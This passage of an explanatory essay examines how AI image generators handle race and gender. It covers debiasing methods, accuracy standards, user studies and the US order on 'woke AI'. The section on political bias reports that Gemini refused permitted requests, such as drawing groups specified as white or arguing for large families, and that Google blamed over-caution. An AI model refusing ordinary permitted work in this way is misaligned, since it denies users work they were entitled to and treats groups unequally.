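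Nizam and Davis acknowledge that GPT-4o can also return wrong figures or misleading sources. And a user could deliberately set a target that excludes a group. In a test with an intentionally extreme target of 80% Black people, 86% of the pictures showed the darkest skin type, so the method would follow an exclusionary target too.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should Be Generated?* that making the target visible doesn't justify it. They asked six language models to invent a CEO in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. One could reasonably compare that share with the share of women among current US chief executives (33.0%), their share among US residents (49.8%) or an equal split (50%). The models' share is too high by all three standards, but the size of the gap depends on which one is used.

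Zheng and colleagues argue that when a prompt asks for an invented person in a real place, the demographic target should be the resident population, because every resident has an equal claim to appear in the role. They consider workforce figures the right target only if the aim is to mirror the workforce, and say a historical reconstruction may need yet another population. Their argument depends on the premise that fictional characters owe something to the people who live in a place, and they acknowledge that others may reject this premise. A system that asks users for a target could at least explain these options rather than just list them.

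### When a system misjudges the context

Nobody appears to have tested all these methods on the same prompts. They would probably differ on one that Gemini failed, a request for a US senator from the 1800s. Every senator in that century was a man and nearly all were white, but two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, represented Mississippi in the 1870s. The last column of the table is a prediction based on how each method works.

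| Method | What it needs to know | Who decides the mix | Probable result for the senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Augmented Intervention with retrieval | Who took part, from Wikipedia | Language model, from the passages | Mostly white men, with Revels and Bruce reflected if the search finds them |
| Prompt rewriting after a vote | Which attributes are open | Language model, by majority | White men only |
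| BioPro | Which gender the model draws too rarely | Developer, who aims for equal shares | Too many women |
| FairImagen | Which directions in the embedding separate groups | Developer, who aims for equal shares | Mostly men if "senator" implies a man strongly enough; race hard to predict |
| Target-based prompting | Statistics, or the user's own target | User | About the right mix if GPT-4o finds figures, equal skin types if it doesn't |

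Methods that work through text are easier to check. If a language model wrongly writes "a female senator" into the prompt, a developer can find the mistake by reading the prompt. BioPro and FairImagen change thousands of numbers with no readable meaning, so a developer can see the mistake only in the picture. But a wrong guess written into the prompt becomes an explicit request.

A system can also mistake an open prompt for a factual one. If it treats "a lawyer" as a request to show who practises law today, the pictures will match the workforce, and the error won't be obvious enough to draw public complaints. DivBench can detect this error through its recall metric, but DoFaiR can't. Developers who tune a system mainly to avoid another Gemini incident may therefore bring back the skew that diversity interventions were meant to correct.

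Even a correct judgement about context doesn't settle how to depict rare exceptions. The vote normally produces one answer for each attribute, so it cannot express "nearly all white". Target-based prompting can, but a group that makes up less than 1% of the total gets no pictures in a set of 50, because its share rounds down to zero. Revels and Bruce would appear only if a user or developer deliberately gave them more than their proportional share of the pictures.

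## What viewers, critics and governments ask of images

Correcting over- or under-diversification requires a target, and researchers don't always keep to one. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* scores DALL·E's pictures 3.2 out of 5 for sex diversity, where 5 means equal numbers of men and women. It then reports that this score "aligns well" with women's 37% share of US physicians, which would score about 3.7. The pictures are well short of an even split but fairly close to the workforce, so whether they count as biased depends on which of the two they should match.

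### Four standards of accuracy

People who argue about generated images mostly judge them against the historical record, current population shares, an even mix of groups, or what the user asked for.

The Critic's *Google has a history problem* argues that images should match the historical record. One of its examples is a Gemini picture of the carmaker Henry Ford as a woman of colour. People who favour diversity can accept the best argument for this standard: most countries kept women and minorities out of powerful positions for centuries, and a varied picture of the US Senate in the 1800s hides that exclusion.

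*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) judges images against current population shares. White men made up 85% of the financial managers Stable Diffusion depicted, although only 44.3% of US financial managers are men of any race. Anyone can check a model against such figures, and a model that matches them gives viewers who trust it a correct idea of the workforce. However, meeting this standard also means reproducing today's inequalities.

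AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, call an even mix of demographic groups perhaps the most intuitive target, and argue that seeing women in scientific jobs can encourage girls to want those jobs. But equal shares depend on how people are grouped. The researchers merged East Asian and Southeast Asian into one category, so an even mix of their six groups gives East and Southeast Asian people 17% of the pictures. Keeping the two categories separate would give them 29%.

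The last standard leaves the decision to the user. It suits fiction, since a novelist who wants a Black general in an alternative history of the German army can ask for one. AlDahoul and colleagues extend the idea to sets of pictures, with a version of Stable Diffusion XL that lets users set the share of each race and gender. *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) objects that tools built only to carry out a user's intentions may entrench the user's assumptions. The standard is also hard to apply in practice, because most prompts don't mention race or gender.

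The table applies each standard to three prompts.

| Standard | "a 1943 German soldier" | "a CEO" | "a medieval farmer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical record | Nearly always a white man | No answer unless the prompt names a company or date | Depends on the place, and good figures rarely exist |
| Present population shares | Today's Germans in an old uniform, which is false | In the United States, about one-third women | Today's farmers, who are irrelevant |
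| Even mix | The pictures that embarrassed Google | Half women, with all races equally common | Every group, wherever the farm is |
| User's stated wish | Silent on race, but the date suggests the user wants history | Silent, so the developer's default decides | Silent on both race and place |

The historical record is clearly the best standard for the soldier, though it includes exceptions. The German army's Indian Legion, for example, had a few thousand men, most of them former prisoners of war. A large set of pictures could reasonably include one of them, but someone who asks for a single German soldier probably wants a typical one.

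For the CEO, the record is no help, and the choice between present shares and an even mix is a choice of values.

The medieval farmer is the hardest case. *Synthetic History*, whose prompts begin in the seventeenth century, could not establish a factual baseline for all the cultures, regions and periods it covered, and medieval records are generally poorer. A hundred pictures of English peasants could each be accurate and still misrepresent the world's medieval farmers. But "medieval" is mainly a term from European history, and many users probably mean Europe. A system could choose a place for each picture and draw someone likely to have lived there. The set would then show varied people without mixing them implausibly within one picture.

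### How users react to automatic diversity

*Synthetic History* cites Shaw and colleagues for the finding that users are more receptive to diversity when a system presents it openly and in context. Their study, also published as *Agonistic Image Generation*, involved 29 students at one American university. In hour-long video calls, each picked a subject, such as "World War II" or "Jesus", and made a collage of ten pictures with a plain image generator. The students then tried to improve their collages with three other interfaces, in varying order. All four used the same image model, FLUX.1 schnell.

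One interface imitated Gemini by having a language model rewrite each prompt according to the leaked DALL·E instruction about descent and gender. Another suggested more detailed versions of the prompt for the user to choose from or edit.

The third, which the researchers designed as an alternative, searched Wikipedia for disputed aspects of the subject. It favoured articles with many edits per editor, a rough sign of controversy. It then offered several interpretations of the prompt, each with a source and an explanation of the common assumption it challenged. Users had to accept an interpretation before generating pictures from it.

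| Result | Automatic diversity | Suggestions | Wikipedia interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures replaced per collage | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Participants who ranked it above automatic diversity for appropriateness | – | 85% | 81% |
| Participants who ranked it above automatic diversity for control | – | 92% | 86% |

Participants gave diversity as a reason for 45% of the pictures they added with the Wikipedia interface and 24% of those they added with the automatic diversity interface. (The paper's introduction gives 48% and 28%, but the gap is about the same.) They gave this reason slightly less often with automatic diversity than with the plain generator, even though the automatic interface was designed to add diversity.

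Many participants rejected the automatic pictures as false. One participant, whose subject was the Chinese Communist Revolution, complained that the racially varied results seemed to put present-day people in the wrong era. Another worried that diverse Second World War soldiers would spread misconceptions about racism. But some participants liked the automatic pictures when the variety seemed true to life, as in a crowd worshipping Jesus.

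The Wikipedia interface also showed non-white people to a participant who asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, but it drew on sources such as the article about Haiti's declaration. The participant had been thinking only of the American declaration and accepted the correction. The added diversity was historically accurate here, so the study isn't evidence that people will accept false pictures if a system is open about them.

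The experiment also doesn't show that openness made the difference. The Wikipedia interface gave an explanation, relied on sources and offered users a choice, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these features. Choice may explain much of the result, since the suggestion interface offered a choice without any sources or political context, and its ratings for appropriateness and control were statistically indistinguishable from the Wikipedia interface's.

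The 29 participants were all students, and the two lead researchers ran the interviews, which may have encouraged favourable comments about the interface they had designed. Participants didn't rate automatic diversity as significantly less appropriate than the plain generator, although they felt less in control with it. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in appropriateness.

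Participants wanted more than accuracy. One who had asked for "an Arab person" rejected a picture of a Sudanese Arab as unfamiliar, while acknowledging that the collage lacked that identity. A system that showed users only what they expected would also have left out the Sudanese man.

Too little diversity also disappoints users. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) gathered responses from 133 crowdworkers and interviewed 14 people from various countries. They found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" were far from what users expected.

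### Whether pictures change beliefs

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered survey experiments with US residents. In one, participants looked at six generated pictures of chefs, dietitians or journalists. Some saw only white people, while others saw one person from each of six racial groups. Everyone then estimated what percentage of US workers in that profession are white. The other experiments asked about men's share of three professions, beards among Middle Eastern men and head coverings among Middle Eastern women. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

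The varied pictures lowered the estimates on all four questions. The skewed pictures raised them on three but had no significant effect on the fourth, how many people in a profession are white. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI system rather than an artist made no significant difference. Labeling a picture as AI-generated may therefore do little to stop it from influencing people.

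AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, which is true only if people's original estimates were too high. Only one in six of the journalists in the varied pictures was white, far below the real share of white journalists in the United States. Pictures like these could make people's beliefs less accurate, even if they weaken a stereotype.

Glickman and Sharot measured a similar effect in an experiment with 100 participants. On each trial, participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward. In a comparison group that saw abstract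 patterns instead, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

The rise of about six percentage points is modest, and Glickman and Sharot measured it immediately after participants saw the pictures, so it may not last. But people may not notice such an influence. In another experiment, participants estimated the movement of dots alongside an accurate algorithm and a biased one. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both algorithms had changed their judgements by the same amount.

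The accurate algorithm also improved participants' own estimates. If accurate pictures would do the same, that is a further argument for matching images to the historical record and to present population shares. But participants were judging moving dots, which is weak evidence about pictures. Neither research team tested historical pictures, so it is unknown whether Gemini's soldiers would change anyone's beliefs about the German army. Most adults know enough about Nazi Germany to reject them, but a false picture of a less familiar event might be more persuasive.

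### Political bias or a brittle repair

Critics who saw political bias in Gemini had better evidence than its images of German soldiers. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (Douthat, 2024), a New York Times column, allows that those images might have come from a rule meant for stock imagery, and bases its case more on what Gemini wrote and refused to draw. Users reported that requests for an image in the style of Norman Rockwell produced lectures about "harmful stereotypes", and that Gemini refused to draw groups specified as white but not groups of other races. It would also write an argument for having no children but not one for having a large family.

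Noahpinion's *This is not a good way to fight racism in America* makes a similar complaint about the refusals and adds that Gemini would depict stereotypes of Native Americans and Asians. *The Gemini Incident Continues* argues that the main problem was that Gemini would hardly draw white people, and that the press got this backwards. It says the New York Times treated the affair as an insult to people of colour, whom Gemini had drawn as Nazis.

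The refusals are the strongest part of this case, because historical ignorance can't explain why a system would draw a happy Black couple but not a happy white one. But they are anecdotes, and they show unequal treatment without establishing a motive. Google attributed its refusals to over-caution, and a filter trained to catch white-supremacist material could plausibly react to the word "white" more often than to other racial terms. Such a fault would affect users in the same way as a deliberate policy.

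The main reply comes from an article by the Australian Academy of the Humanities. It attributes the errors to a brittle technical fix for a real problem, noting that DALL·E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO". Retraining a model is expensive, so companies adjust the prompts instead, and the adjustment fails in contexts nobody considered. The article describes the political reading as "paranoid whiteness", a fear of racial replacement that a technical error seems to confirm.

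This explains the soldiers well, but not the refusals of explicit requests, which the article doesn't discuss. Calling the critics paranoid doesn't answer their objections. Both sides may be partly right. The method was crude, but somebody at Google decided which skew to correct and how strongly, and that decision involved values, as would a decision to leave DALL·E 2's white male executives alone.

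How much this matters depends partly on whether users have alternatives. Douthat argues that such behaviour will be a serious matter if AI becomes as powerful as its builders expect, though he considers the view that people would simply abandon a search engine that behaved like Gemini. Brown quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called for many specialised assistants built on open models, comparable to a free and diverse press. Competition alone didn't provide that variety in early 2024, since Meta's and Adobe's generators soon made the same kind of error as Google's. Open models let users avoid hidden instructions but don't remove demographic skew.

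### Whether accurate fakes are a better goal

Some critics reject the idea that Google should have drawn the soldiers correctly. Gilliard (2024) opens *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, an article in The Atlantic, by asking whether there is a right way to create fake images of Nazis. In a passage that Mind Matters (2024) quotes, Gilliard calls Google's approach "synthetic inclusion", a technological sheen of diversity. Gilliard argues that neither the chatbot nor its training data will ever fully mirror reality, because the product turns its developers' priorities into code meant to engage users, and doesn't treat all users as equally valuable.

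GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history* notes that language models imitate style and are not sources of truth. *Synthetic History* cites the legal scholars Tonja Jacobi and Matthew Sag for the phrase "Black Nazi Problem". Their 2024 article is titled *We Are the AI Problem*.

Gilliard's question is a good one, because correcting the soldiers' race doesn't make a generated picture into evidence. It may even make the picture more misleading. Hardly anyone would mistake a picture of an Asian woman in Wehrmacht uniform for a real photograph from 1943, but a convincing picture of a white soldier could easily end up in a textbook or documentary, presented as real.

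The reply is that people have always made pictures of a past they didn't witness. A film about the war needs actors who look like German soldiers, and a museum may want an illustration of a battle that nobody photographed. For such uses, a picture that shows the right people is better than one that doesn't, provided viewers know it is an illustration. AlDahoul and colleagues' result suggests that the picture will influence viewers even when they know this, which makes accuracy more important.

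Shaw and colleagues raise a different objection to accuracy, citing the musical *Hamilton*, which won acclaim with people of colour playing the Founding Fathers. They are right that an inaccurate depiction isn't always bad. But a theatre audience knows about the casting and has chosen to see it, whereas Gemini's users asked for the Founding Fathers and got an interpretation they hadn't requested. *Synthetic History* takes a middle position, treating historical plausibility as one way to evaluate a picture, alongside cultural sensitivity, aesthetic quality and faithfulness to the prompt.

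### The US order on "woke AI"

American politicians reacted to Gemini within weeks. Brown reports that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Google's parent company for all its documents on Gemini's inputs and content moderation, including any about promoting diversity. Montana's attorney general also sought internal documents. Brown opposes this kind of pressure on a technology at such an early stage.

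On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It governs which AI models federal agencies may buy, but companies can still sell other models to everyone else. Its first example is an unnamed model that drew popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers with the wrong race or sex, which the order attributes to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The model was evidently Google's, but the company has never explained its tuning in that much detail. The order also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races.

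The order sets two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer requests for factual information or analysis truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

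Pictures prompted the order, but its binding part covers language models, which it defines as models that can produce natural-language responses. That definition includes chatbots that also draw pictures but not separate image generators. Even for a chatbot, it is unclear whether the prompt "draw a German soldier from 1943" counts as a request for factual information.

The order favours two of the four standards, the historical record for factual questions and the user's wishes for ideological ones. It doesn't set a demographic target for open prompts such as "a CEO". Its introduction condemns the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which suggests that developers should leave a model's default mix of people alone. But that mix also results from developers' choices, and it can differ greatly from the real workforce.

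The order also lets companies meet the neutrality condition by disclosing their hidden instructions or other relevant documents. A company that disclosed an instruction to vary race and gender in pictures of CEOs could therefore have a good case that it complies. Disclosure wouldn't excuse the same instruction if it caused the model to answer factual questions about history incorrectly, because the truth-seeking condition has no such exception.

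### From the order to contracts

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The office's director, Vought (2025), requires agencies to include both conditions in every new contract for a language model and gives them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vought repeats the neutrality condition but leaves out the order's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma.

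At a minimum, sellers must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, a user guide and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more can ask for the hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance to decide what documents to request, and only "where practicable".

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets out a standard contract clause for these principles. The letter took effect on 8 May 2026, two months after the deadline for updating policies. The clause applies to all "AI Systems" that a contractor provides, so it could cover an image generator. If a contractor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend use of the system or end the contract. The letter doesn't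 yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, including those for running most of the national laboratories.

The clause also requires contractors to test for demographic and political bias, using "prompt-pair" tests where feasible. When such a test swaps the group a prompt mentions, it applies a form of difference-unaware fairness. This would have been a good way to catch Gemini's unequal refusals, but it wouldn't have caught the German soldiers, because that prompt mentioned no racial group. Such tests can also penalise truthful answers about real group differences. To meet the clause's requirements for both accuracy and equal treatment, a contractor would need to keep questions about those differences out of the test or accept different answers to them.

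Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the budget office's guidance for letting sellers evaluate their own products and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", and can wait until they are about to extend them. The criticism seems fair, especially for image generators, because companies have published so little about who appears in their pictures.

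The order and the Department of Energy's letter have no expiry date. The budget office's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless its director decides otherwise. None of the three documents specifies how to test whether a picture of the past shows the right people.

Other governments have written broader rules. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity and sex and to make generated content more accurate. These requirements could apply to both demographic skew and false historical pictures. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images as artificial but does not regulate the race or gender of the people in them.
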